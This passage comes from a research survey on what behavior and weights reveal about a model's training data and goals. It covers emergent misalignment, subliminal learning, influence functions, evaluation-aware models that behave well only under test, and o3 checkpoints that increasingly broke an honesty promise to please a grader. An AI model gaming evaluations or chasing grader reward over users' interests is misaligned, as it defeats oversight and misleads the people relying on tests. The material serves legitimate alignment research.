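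More detailed tests narrow down the possible training data. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception, discrimination and flattery. On the usual eight questions, the models fine-tuned on insecure code and those fine-tuned on misaligned mathematics both had an average rate of 0.00. But the code raised discrimination by 0.18 and the mathematics raised deception by 0.31, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible change. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehavior.

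These profiles still don't identify the dataset, because they also depend on the model. The average change over the same 13 datasets was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The profiles also became more alike among the models that misbehaved most. The team trained each combination only once, so nobody knows how much of the difference between two profiles is due to chance.

In these experiments, models recommended violence although their training text contained none, so the natural approach of searching for text that resembles the misbehavior would fail. The content of the data still matters in some cases. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers found broad misbehavior after fine-tuning on bad advice but not after fine-tuning on matching good advice. Domingues and colleagues likewise saw almost no effect when they kept the prompts and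 replaced the bad answers with good ones. For those datasets, the quality of the answers was a better clue than their topic.

Some influences on a model's behavior have nothing to do with meaning. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), changing the format of the prompts while keeping their content reduced emergent misalignment by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover after a few good examples, largely because the responses differed in length.

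In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found the effect consistently across random seeds in only 2 of 12 open models. It usually appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping training earlier could have prevented the misbehavior without changing the data.

### Subliminal learning

A careful reader of the insecure code could at least notice its flaws. In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through data with no visible relation to it. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the standard design:

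1. The experimenter tells a model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and asks it to continue lists of numbers.
2. A filter discards every answer that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format.
3. The experimenter fine-tunes a student, which starts from the same base model as the teacher, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. The experimenter asks the student to name its favorite animal.

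After training on the same set of about 25,800 lists, one student named the cat 87% of the time and another 3% of the time. The first used a rank-1 adapter, a small correction to the weights that can change each weight matrix in only one direction, while the second could change all its weights freely. An investigator could not have predicted the outcome without knowing the training method.

Researchers have disagreed about how general the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) raised a student's preference for wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%, but only to 12.9% when they tested it without the system prompt used in training. They saw no transfer when they trained all the weights, and concluded that adapters cause the effect. Feng and colleagues then adjusted the learning rate for each adapter size and found that larger adapters mainly need more data.

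In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced transfer in a small model without adapters, so adapters are not necessary for transfer. The size of the effect, however, depends heavily on the training settings.

Researchers also disagree about whether the teacher and student must share their initial weights. Cloud and colleagues, who discovered subliminal learning, found no transfer through numbers between models with different initial weights. They also proved that, under suitable conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same initial weights in the teacher's direction. Tang and colleagues tested this with versions of Pythia, a family of small open models, all trained on the same text. They counted the students that preferred the chosen animal more strongly than every control student did.

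| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Shared initial weights helped a lot but were not necessary. Even with neither shared, 5,010 students exceeded every control, while chance would rarely have produced more than 586 such students. In OLMo, another family of open models, shared initial weights gave no advantage when the training text differed. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required so much training that the students' general language ability suffered.

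Subliminal learning is a harder problem than emergent misalignment for anyone who infers training causes from meaning. A student model that prefers cats might have acquired the preference from essays about cats or from lists of numbers. Conversely, lists that look alike to a reader can produce a preference for cats in one student and for wolves in another. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the finding to skills. A student became better at counting letters after training on the answers that a model better at counting gave to ordinary instructions.

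The lists contain a statistical trace of the teacher's preference. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in them with one drawn at random, in proportion to how often the teacher had started an answer with it. In Pythia, 40% to 92% of the transfer survived, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo. An investigator who compared the lists with those of an ordinary model might therefore notice something unusual. But the investigator would need records of how the lists were made to learn that the cause was an instruction about cats, because that instruction was never in the student's training data.

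### The order of the data

The order of the examples, which varies with the random seed, can also obscure which dataset a model was trained on. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, fine-tuned a model with about a billion weights on two mixtures of mathematics and code, split 50/50 and 70/30. Each mixture had 25 runs that differed only in how the data was shuffled. Comparing one run from each mixture gave the opposite result to comparing the averages 16.5% of the time at the lowest of three learning rates and 43.7% of the time at the highest. The differences in prediction error were small, but someone trying to infer the mixture from a single run's error could easily have chosen the wrong one.

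Order has this effect partly because common training algorithms keep a running average of past gradients, so an early batch influences more updates than a late one. For one stretch of 16 steps, Sweeney calculated a weight of 0.815 for the first batch and 0.100 for the last.

Some effects of data order appear only after further training. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small models on the same statements about the positions of cities, varying only the initial weights and the data order. The models' final errors were within 5% of each other. They then taught every model a new task using groups of cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. On questions that mixed the two regions, the models' accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50.

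Next, they combined the initial weights of ten runs with the data orders of the same ten. Good results came from particular combinations of the two, and a run's original score did not predict how well its initial weights did with other orders or how well its order did with other initial weights.

Later training data can also hide the influence of earlier data. The OpenAI researchers found that 200 benign examples, given after the insecure code, completely suppressed the misbehavior, so the model no longer showed signs of the insecure code on their tests. Different prompts might still reveal those signs, since Domingues and colleagues report that some remedies leave misbehavior that returns in particular contexts.

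A model's weights can preserve information about training order that its behavior does not show. *Commutator Memory* (Sweeney, 2026) trained two copies of a model on the same two sources in opposite orders. A calculation on their weights identified which copy was which in 92% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. The calculation requires both trained copies and gradients from both sources, so this is a much narrower problem than recovering the training data.

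### Whether the weights fix the data

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, asked whether a developer could prove that a particular record was not used in training, for instance after a deletion request. The proposed proof is a log of the weights at each step and the batch of examples that led to the next step, which gives a verifier far more information than the final model alone. The verifier recomputes each step and accepts the log if the results match the logged weights within some tolerance.

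Thudi and colleagues concluded that such a log cannot be formal proof that a record was absent. Each update depends on the average gradient over a batch, and different batches can have the same average, just as 1 and 3 have the same average as 2 and 2. They also proved that two datasets are interchangeable at zero tolerance exactly when they can produce the same sequences of weights from the same start. Such datasets form an equivalence class, even for an observer who sees the weights at every step.

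One analogy compares training to building a castle from borrowed Lego bricks. If two friends lend identical bricks and the builder uses only one, the finished castle doesn't show whose brick it contains. Likewise, if two documents are identical and only one was used in training, the weights cannot show which. This is a historical form of overdetermination, since either document would have been sufficient to produce the same weights.

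How much this result matters in practice depends on how many other datasets would fit. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) point out that infinitely many batches may match if their entries can be any real numbers. But real data must meet stricter conditions. For example, each pixel value in an image must be between 0 and 255. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding a different batch that matches exactly under such conditions may be computationally infeasible, even for simple models.

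They also measured how precisely a verifier can check a log. Recomputing a step on the same or different hardware gives slightly different weights, because rounding depends on the order of additions. When every example in a batch differed from the original, existing methods left a mismatch at least 10,000 times larger than this rounding noise in standard 32-bit arithmetic. When only one example differed, the mismatch was sometimes much closer to the noise. A log is therefore better evidence about a whole batch than about a single record. These results cover only small networks (up to 5.7 million weights) and the methods known at the time, so they do not prove that the data is unique.

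*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) gives mathematical bounds that don't depend on any particular method. Its simplest case is linear regression, where the model predicts y from the inputs x as w·x + b. The prediction error is e = w·x + b − y, the gradient for b is e, and the gradient for w is e times x. If e is not zero, the first gradient gives e, the second then gives x, and the two together give y, so exactly one record fits. Without b, a curve of records fits, but it has zero volume in the space of all possible records.

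The set of matching records is larger when the verifier allows a tolerance ε. For linear regression with d inputs, Dixit and colleagues prove that this set's share of a bounded region is at most proportional to ε^d when ε is small. With ten inputs, halving ε divides this bound by 1,024.

For a broader class of models, the bound is proportional to ε^((d−r)/2), where r counts the directions in which changing a record barely changes its gradient. With d = 10 and r = 2, halving the tolerance makes the bound only 16 times smaller, and if r is close to d, the bound hardly shrinks. These insensitive directions correspond to small singular values, which also caused the instability in the example with two data sources.

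Dixit and colleagues conclude that a record drawn at random from realistic data is very unlikely to match. This addresses how common the substitutes described by Thudi and colleagues are, but not whether they exist. An exact copy of the original record also has zero volume, yet it matches perfectly. The bounds also assume that the verifier sees the weights before and after a particular update. A verifier with only the finished model sees the combined effect of every update, and one with only the model's answers sees even less.

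### Ordinary data and constructed data

Repetition is the clearest source of non-uniqueness in ordinary data, since web text states the same facts repeatedly. Two samples from the same source are also hard to tell apart. According to Suliman and colleagues, Thudi and colleagues proved that as batches from two such samples grow, the probability that they can be matched within any given tolerance approaches 1. This prevents an investigator from identifying the exact documents but matters little to someone who wants to know what kind of text the model learned from.

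Most of the evidence that very different kinds of data lead to the same misbehavior comes from datasets that researchers built or selected for the purpose. When the OpenAI researchers fine-tuned models on natural, human-written data, broad misbehavior appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Ordinary datasets may therefore not be as interchangeable as the constructed ones.

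Subliminal learning is harder to classify. Few developers would train a model on numbers from another model that had been told to love cats, but many train models on text that other models wrote. Feng and colleagues also studied answers to ordinary instructions, after filters had removed every reference to the teacher's preference. The student still picked up the preference, although later work found that people and models could often identify subtle traces of it in the answers.

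Apart from duplicates and near-duplicates, substitute training records are almost always constructed deliberately. A developer with an honest log therefore has little reason to worry that some unrelated dataset would explain the log equally well. An investigator who has only the model's behavior, not the log, has to choose among datasets that may differ in content, format and order while producing much the same answers.

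## The view that behavior cannot fix the goal

No training record contains a model's goal, so developers have to infer it from the model's behavior. A model that pursues the wrong goal may show no sign of it until it is in a situation where that goal and the intended one lead to different actions.

### A coin at the end of the level

In goal misgeneralization, a model keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its developers rewarded. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to run and jump through the levels of a video game, rewarding it for collecting a coin. As *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* recounts, the agent learned to run to the right instead. The coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level, so both goals led to the same moves. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it.

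The agent's behavior in the new levels ruled out the coin as its only target, but didn't show what the target was. An agent whose goal is to move right and an agent whose goal is to reach the far wall would both run past the coin.

### Predicting an agent whose goal is known

Even an observer who knows an agent's goal may not be able to predict its choices, because they also depend on what the agent believes about the world. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much past behavior reveals about an agent's choices in a new environment.

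They assume that the agent acts on a world model, a set of cause-and-effect rules for how each variable depends on the others and on hidden factors. The agent makes the decision with the highest expected utility according to this model. The observer sees the circumstances, the decisions and the results, including the utility, but not the world model.

An agent is grounded in an environment if its world model gives the right probabilities for every possible outcome of each possible decision there. The observer can predict a grounded agent in that environment. In a new environment, the agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

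The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Blood pressure is either 0 or 1, and the outcome is either good or bad. Patients fall into five equally common types, but nobody can see a patient's type.

| Patient type | Natural blood pressure | Outcome with treatment 0 | Outcome with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Bad | Good |
| 2 | 0 | Bad | Good |
| 3 | 0 | Good | Bad |
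| 4 | 1 | Good | Good |
| 5 | 0 | Bad | Bad |

Now suppose every patient also takes a second drug that fixes blood pressure at 1. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1. Nobody has seen how the other three types respond at that pressure, so the AI's world model could contain any answer. Bellot and colleagues give two world models that both match every observation:

| World model | Good outcomes with treatment 0 | Good outcomes with treatment 1 | Treatment the AI would choose |
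|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80% | 1 |
| Second | 80% | 40% | 0 |

In the first model, treatment 1 works for types 3 and 5 at the new pressure, and treatment 0 works for none of the three unseen types. In the second, treatment 0 works for all three and treatment 1 for none. Data from more patients without the second drug would not help the observer choose between the models, because both predict the same results for those patients.

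The observations still limit what the AI can believe. Treatment 1 helps patients of both types 1 and 4, while treatment 0 helps only one of these types, which gives treatment 1 a lead of 20 percentage points over the whole population. The other 60% of patients can move that lead by at most 60 points in either direction, so the AI must believe that treatment 1's advantage is between −40 and +80 points. This is an example of partial identification, in which the observer learns only a range. Here the range is too wide to rule out either treatment.

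Their first theorem gives the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision after an intervention fixes a variable at some value. In the simplest case, where the agent has no other information about the patient, the observer compares the worst case for one decision with the best case for another. The worst case assumes that the first decision fails whenever the variable would not have had that value naturally, and the best case assumes that the second succeeds in all those cases. If the first decision's worst case is better than the second's best case, the agent will not choose the second. If no pair of decisions passes this test, the observer can rule out nothing, because each decision is at least as good as the alternatives under some world model that fits the data.

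Suppose that 90 of every 100 patients naturally had a blood pressure of 1, and that among those 90, treatment 1 worked for 70 and treatment 0 for 20. If the drug set everyone's pressure to 1, treatment 1 would work for at least 70% of all patients and treatment 0 for at most 30%. The observer could then be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0. An auditor could use the same reasoning to rule out a dangerous action without knowing which of the remaining actions the agent would take.

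Bellot and colleagues also prove that watching the agent in several environments can narrow the range. But if the agent learns only that some variable will behave differently, and not how, the agent's past behavior rules out nothing.

All of this assumes that the observer can see the utility the agent is maximizing. Suppose instead that the medical AI pursues its own idea of health, and the observer knows only that the AI counts a good measured outcome as good at least 90% of the time. The guaranteed range for treatment 1's advantage then widens to between −64 and +82 points. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's idea of health relates to the measured outcome, the range is −100 to +100, which rules nothing out. An observer who doesn't know the goal must therefore assume something about how it relates to the measured reward, because the AI's choices alone can't reveal that relationship.

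### Evaluations and what lies outside them

Developers usually judge a model's goals by testing it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks what such tests can establish if a model can pick up cues that it is being tested. The theorem treats an alignment hypothesis as a complete description of how a model would act in every possible interaction, and makes three assumptions:

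1. The evaluators see the model's behavior only in a finite set of interactions.
2. The hypotheses under consideration include models that act differently when they detect signs of a test.
3. Two of these hypotheses predict the same behavior in every tested interaction but different behavior elsewhere.

Therefore, no analysis of the test results can distinguish the two hypotheses. Repeating the tests, or adding more from the same set, only gives a more precise measurement of behavior that both hypotheses predict.

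The proof is short because the third assumption comes close to stating the conclusion. The second isn't necessary, since the tests can't distinguish two models that behave the same in all of them, whether or not the models recognize the tests. The cues do give a reason to expect such pairs in practice, because a model that recognizes tests could behave well in all of them. The first assumption holds for any real evaluation. The theorem's practical importance therefore depends on how likely a real model is to behave well in every test and badly elsewhere, and the proof shows only that such a model is possible. Santos-Grueiro describes the result as conditional and notes that it assumes that no other constraint fixes behavior outside the tests.

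In a simulation that illustrates the problem, two agents cross a grid that contains deadly lava. One always avoids the lava, while the other avoids it only when it sees guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. The test layouts always had guardrails, but only half of the later layouts did.

| Agent | Failures in testing | Failures in later use |
|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0.009% | 0.024% |
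| Careful only near guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

Each figure comes from 100,000 runs. A few runs without guardrails would have been enough to tell the agents apart, but even a million more with guardrails would not.

Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to switch behavior on cue. The model learned to output a refusal label when the system prompt indicated an evaluation and a compliance label when it indicated real use. It did this perfectly on new user requests when the system prompts were unchanged. But when Santos-Grueiro reworded the system prompts, the model gave the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases, and in two thirds of all cases it gave no valid label. This model was easy to expose because it had learned the cue's wording rather than its meaning.

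More capable models can recognize a test by its meaning. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 saw that a prompt set the grader's wishes against the user's, treated it as a test, and wrote what the user wanted.

Evaluators can respond by making tests harder to distinguish from real use. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much this achieves:

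V ≤ √(2I).

Here V is the largest difference between testing and real use in the probability of any set of actions, and I is the mutual information between the situation (testing or real use) and what the model observes, which measures how well the model can tell the two situations apart. If I is 0.005 (in units based on natural logarithms), these probabilities can differ by at most 10 percentage points. This limit is reassuring about common behavior, but it doesn't rule out rare failures. A model that did something disastrous in one of every thousand real conversations, and never in a test, would be well within it.

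### Whether a goal leaves a trace in the weights

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goals are multiply realizable, meaning that many different internal arrangements can make a system pursue the same goal. If so, an investigator who searches a model's weights for its goal may have no particular pattern to look for.

To test this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial tasks. Both tasks involved separating two clusters of points, but the clusters' positions and spreads differed between tasks. They then trained a second classifier, called a probe, to predict from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Both simple and more complex probes did no better than chance.

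This shows only that these probes could not read the task from these weights, which may still contain traces of it. A network's weights determine its answer to every input, so one could run the network on both tasks and see which it does better. If that identified the training task, the weights contained the information in a form the probes missed. If the network did both tasks equally well, the two "goals" would not be usefully different for that network. Separating clusters of points also involves no planning or choice between outcomes, so the result is weak evidence about a language model that acts over many steps.

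Some evidence from larger models suggests the opposite. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al.) reports that Anthropic studied the internal activity of its model Claude Fable 5 during training. Simple probes could distinguish environments where cheating was easier from those where it was harder. Suppressing the model's internal representation of a grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward. These results show that the model represented graders and used that information, but they don't show that its goal was to please them.

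Rajcic and Søgaard also make a conceptual argument that doesn't depend on their experiment. When a mouse runs toward cheese, it may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Each description can be divided further, such as into cheese now or cheese later, so no measurement settles what the mouse wants. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness reflects how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system.

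Few practical questions, however, need a final answer about a model's goal. A developer who wants to know whether a model would break a promise to please its grader only has to tell two possible goals apart, without distinguishing every refinement of them. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state the assumptions behind them.

### Giving a model opposed beliefs

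The new route from A to C separated two rewards that had produced the same behavior. Højmark and colleagues, working at Apollo Research and OpenAI, did something similar for two goals of a language model: pleasing its grader and serving its users or developers. They changed what the model believed each party wanted. The method has three steps:

1. The researchers generate two sets of fictional documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. In one set, the grader rewards list comprehensions and users prefer for-loops. In the other, the preferences are reversed.
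2. They fine-tune one copy of the model on each set, which contains about 20 million tokens.
3. They give both copies the same coding tasks and compare how often each uses comprehensions.

The first copy will use more comprehensions if the model follows the grader, and the second will if it serves users. The documents describe only what people and graders want, not how AI models behave, so the model can't just copy AI behavior it has read about.

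The test worked only when the two parties wanted opposite things. The team first tried documents about one party at a time, on models they had deliberately trained to please a known party. Behavior shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, decided that the leadership would support the law, and wrote comprehensions. When the documents set two parties against each other, each model consistently sided with the party it had been trained to please.

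The team then applied the method to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had explicitly promised to be honest and could finish only by breaking that promise. The documents put the grader and OpenAI's leadership in conflict.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
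|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints also tended to side more with the grader as training went on, while their choices between other parties changed much less. Training a separate open model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 points.

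These results answer the objection that behavior can never separate pleasing the grader from serving users. The method changes the model's beliefs, which requires permission to fine-tune it. The results don't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it in order to avoid being modified, since both would follow the grader. They also cover only the tasks the team tried, and the team could not rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favored one party.

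Grader-following may not grow in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project that attempted a replication, tested checkpoints of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. One explanation is that Olmo 3's training did not produce the tendency. The result is also weaker evidence if the documents did not change the model's beliefs strongly enough.

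### Selection as a prior over goals

Another reply is that, although several goals fit the behavior, knowledge of training makes some of them more probable than others. The behavioral selection model treats training as a competition between cognitive patterns. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes the model's definition of a cognitive pattern as a computation inside the AI that influences the AI's actions. A pattern's influence is the degree to which it is counterfactually responsible for those actions. Patterns that lead to highly rewarded behavior gain influence, and the others lose it.

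Suppose 20% of a model's answers come from trying to please the grader and 80% from trying to help the user, and each training step multiplies the probability of an answer by its score. If the grader-pleasing answers score 0.9 on average and the others score 0.6, the grader-pleasing share rises to 27% after one step and about 94% after ten. If both kinds score 0.9, the share stays at 20% however long training lasts.

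Selection therefore favors one goal over another only if the two lead to different scores somewhere in training. If they always score the same, the outcome depends on how common each was at the start. In this calculation, a goal whose initial frequency is exactly zero stays at zero, because it produces no answers for the reward to strengthen.

Experiments support the mechanism. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the change in a trait's average level to how strongly the trait correlates with success. In a simulated policy with 512 prompts and 16 actions for each, traits that were not part of the reward function became more common if they correlated positively with reward and less common if they correlated negatively. The paper also applies the equation to small language models.

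In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research presented a broader framework, which Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) calls Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the team checked it in several kinds of reinforcement learning. One prediction is that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Every task can strengthen a habit of working out what the grader rewards, whereas a habit that helps only with spreadsheets is strengthened only by spreadsheet tasks.

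*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. Even if reward-seeking is very rare at the start, enough variety in training can make it dominate. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor.

The o3 results fit this account, because the model sided more with the grader as training continued. They don't test the prediction about variety, which would require comparing runs with more and less varied tasks. The result on Olmo 3 suggests that reinforcement learning does not always have this effect.

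*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) shows why the simple calculation can mislead. Small models played a game where a familiar key usually worked but a hammer was sometimes the better choice. How often a model tried the hammer at a given decision barely predicted whether that decision improved. In one run, the model never tried the hammer under one of the game's rules during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching to the hammer under that rule rose by 93 percentage points. What the model learned elsewhere had carried over, so an observer who tracked rewards decision by decision would have missed the cause.

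*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proves, in a simplified setting, that selection inside a sandbox favors a policy of always doing the assigned task, whatever objectives the agent was built with. A theory of selection can therefore predict what a model will do in training better than it can predict why the model will do it.

A selection argument used to infer a goal works like the penalty in regularization, favoring one explanation over another when both fit the data equally well. If two goals predict exactly the same behavior, observing that behavior doesn't change their relative odds. An observer who starts out thinking reward-seeking is four times as likely as the intended goal will still think so after a million well-behaved answers. To justify those odds, the observer needs to know how common each motive was before reinforcement learning and how well each scored in the training environments,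 which can't be learned from the finished model's answers alone.

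## The view that sound assumptions suffice: attributing behavior to data

According to the second answer, assumptions about training can determine the causes that behavior alone leaves undetermined. Researchers have developed this idea furthest in training data attribution, a set of methods that score how much each training example contributed to a behavior. The best-known method, the influence function, contains an explicit inversion, so we can see exactly where the problem becomes ill-posed and which assumption makes it well-posed.

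### From reweighting one example to a score

Retraining a model without an example shows what the example contributed, but doing this for each of millions of examples would take too much computation. An influence function estimates the result from the finished model alone. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) traces the technique to robust statistics in the 1970s and credits Koh and Liang with bringing it to machine learning in 2017.

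Let J(θ) be the average loss, or prediction error, over N training examples, and suppose training found the weights θ that minimize it. To remove an example z gradually, minimize J(θ) − εL(z, θ) instead, where L(z, θ) is the loss on z. At ε = 0 nothing has changed, and at ε = 1/N the example is gone. The formula follows in four steps:

1. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇J(θ) − ε∇L(z, θ) = 0 for every ε.
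2. Differentiating this with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives H·dθ/dε − ∇L(z) = 0. The matrix H, called the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of J. It measures curvature, or how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from the minimum in each direction.
3. Solving for the change in the weights gives dθ/dε = H⁻¹∇L(z).
4. Multiplying by the step 1/N and by the gradient of the measurement m gives the effect of removing z:

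change in m ≈ (1/N) ∇m · H⁻¹∇L(z).

This is a change caused by removal, so its sign is opposite to that of Inf(z) as defined earlier.

For example, suppose the model is a single number θ, trained on the values 1, 2, 3 and 10 with a loss of half the squared error. The best θ is their mean, 4. The gradient for the value 10 is 4 − 10 = −6 and the curvature is 1, so the formula predicts that removing this value will change θ by −6/4 = −1.5. The mean of the remaining values is 2, so the real change is −2, and the estimate has the right sign but is too small in magnitude.

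### Where the inversion fails in a neural network

Step 3 divides by the curvature in each direction. A network with more weights than examples usually has flat directions, along which the weights can move without changing the training loss. The curvature there is zero, so H has no inverse and many weight changes satisfy step 2. Where the curvature is tiny but not zero, the inverse exists but greatly magnifies any error in the gradients. The two-source example had the same non-uniqueness and instability, with singular values in place of curvatures.

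Some directions have negative curvature, meaning the loss falls as the weights move away. Dividing by that curvature reverses the sign of the direction's contribution, so an example that supports a behavior can appear to suppress it.

Step 1 also fails if training stops before a minimum, as it normally does. The gradient is then not zero, and retraining without z would change the model partly because of the extra training. As Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues note in *Under the Influence* (2026), the formula assumes a true minimum with positive curvature in every direction, and neural networks usually meet neither condition.

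### Damping as Tikhonov regularization

The standard repair has two parts. First, one replaces H with the Gauss–Newton matrix G, an approximation that has no negative curvature when the loss is a convex function of the model's outputs, as the usual losses are. Then one adds a positive constant λ, the damping, to every curvature before inverting:

score = ∇m · (G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z).

The damped weight change is the vector u that minimizes

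½u · Gu − u · ∇L(z) + (λ/2)|u|².

The last term is Tikhonov's penalty applied to changes in the weights. It matters most in flat directions, where the data do little to determine how far the weights should move.

The choice of λ can change which training example scores higher. Suppose a model has two directions with curvatures 1 and 0.001, and the behavior under study has gradient (1, 0.1). Training example P has gradient (3, 0.1) and Q has gradient (0.5, 0.5). The scores below omit the factor 1/N, which is the same for both.

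| Damping | Score of P | Score of Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.0 | 50.5 |
| 0.001 | 8.0 | 25.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.95 |

With damping of 0.001, Q's score is 0.5/1.001 + 0.05/0.002, and almost all of it comes from the flat direction. Damping of 0.1 removes most of that contribution, and P scores higher. The ranking switches at a damping of about 0.015, even though the model, the behavior and the training examples stay the same.

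An investigator who knows how long the model trained has some basis for choosing. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) start from the individual steps of training, without assuming that training reached a minimum. They find that stopping early has roughly the same effect as damping of 1/(learning rate × number of steps). With a learning rate of 0.1, damping of 0.001 corresponds to 10,000 steps and damping of 0.1 to 100 steps. Both rankings in the table can therefore be right, each for a different training run. In a run of 100 steps, the weights barely move along the flat direction, so Q has little effect on the behavior through it.

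This derivation itself assumes that curvature and average gradients stay steady during training. Bae, Lin and colleagues relax this assumption by dividing training into segments, which also lets them handle models trained in several stages. Later stages can reduce an early example's effect. For example, a later stage whose learning rate times number of steps equals 10 erases nearly all of the effect in a direction with curvature 1 but leaves 99% of it in a direction with curvature 0.001. In their experiments, the method predicted the results of retraining better than existing methods did, particularly for multi-stage and unfinished training.

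### What damped influence estimates

In 2020, Basu, Pope and Feizi compared influence estimates for neural networks with actual retraining and concluded that the estimates for deep networks are fragile and often wrong. How well the estimates agreed with retraining depended on the network's width and depth, the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights during training), how the inverse was computed and which test example was chosen.

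Bae, Ng and colleagues divided the disagreement into five parts. Two are calculation errors, which come from treating a curved response as a straight line and from solving the equations only approximately. The other three arise because the damped formula describes a different experiment from retraining. It starts from the finished weights rather than the original random ones, penalizes movement away from the finished weights, and leaves out the effect of further training. These three parts made up most of the disagreement in every task the researchers tried.

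The experiment that the damped formula does describe has a precise definition. Starting from the finished weights θˢ, one looks for the weights θ that minimize

(1/N) Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)|θ − θˢ|².

Here f(θ, xᵢ) is the model's prediction on training input xᵢ, and D is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far that prediction is from the finished model's. Bae, Ng and colleagues call the solution the proximal Bregman response. It describes how the finished model would change if we made it do worse on z while keeping its weights and its predictions on the training data close to what they were. The damped formula gives exactly the rate at which this solution starts to move as ε rises from zero, so *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the formula as an exact influence on a different object.

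Bae, Ng and colleagues studied several networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. For each network, they removed 20 training examples, one at a time, and compared the estimated change in test loss with the change under each of three procedures. The table gives the correlations.

| Network | Retraining from the original starting weights | Further training from the finished weights | Proximal Bregman response |
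|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The correlations in the first two columns are rough because they rest on only 20 removals per network, but they are clearly far below those in the last column.

Bae, Ng and colleagues argue that the new question serves many of the same purposes as the old one, such as finding mislabeled examples. Grosse and colleagues adopted it in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which first applied the method to large language models. A high damped score shows only that the finished model is sensitive to an example. It doesn't show that the example was a counterfactual cause, because a model trained without it could have learned the same behavior from something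 else.

### When the estimates match retraining

For simpler models, such as logistic regression, the loss has a single minimum and the formula's assumptions largely hold. The remaining question is how large the error is.

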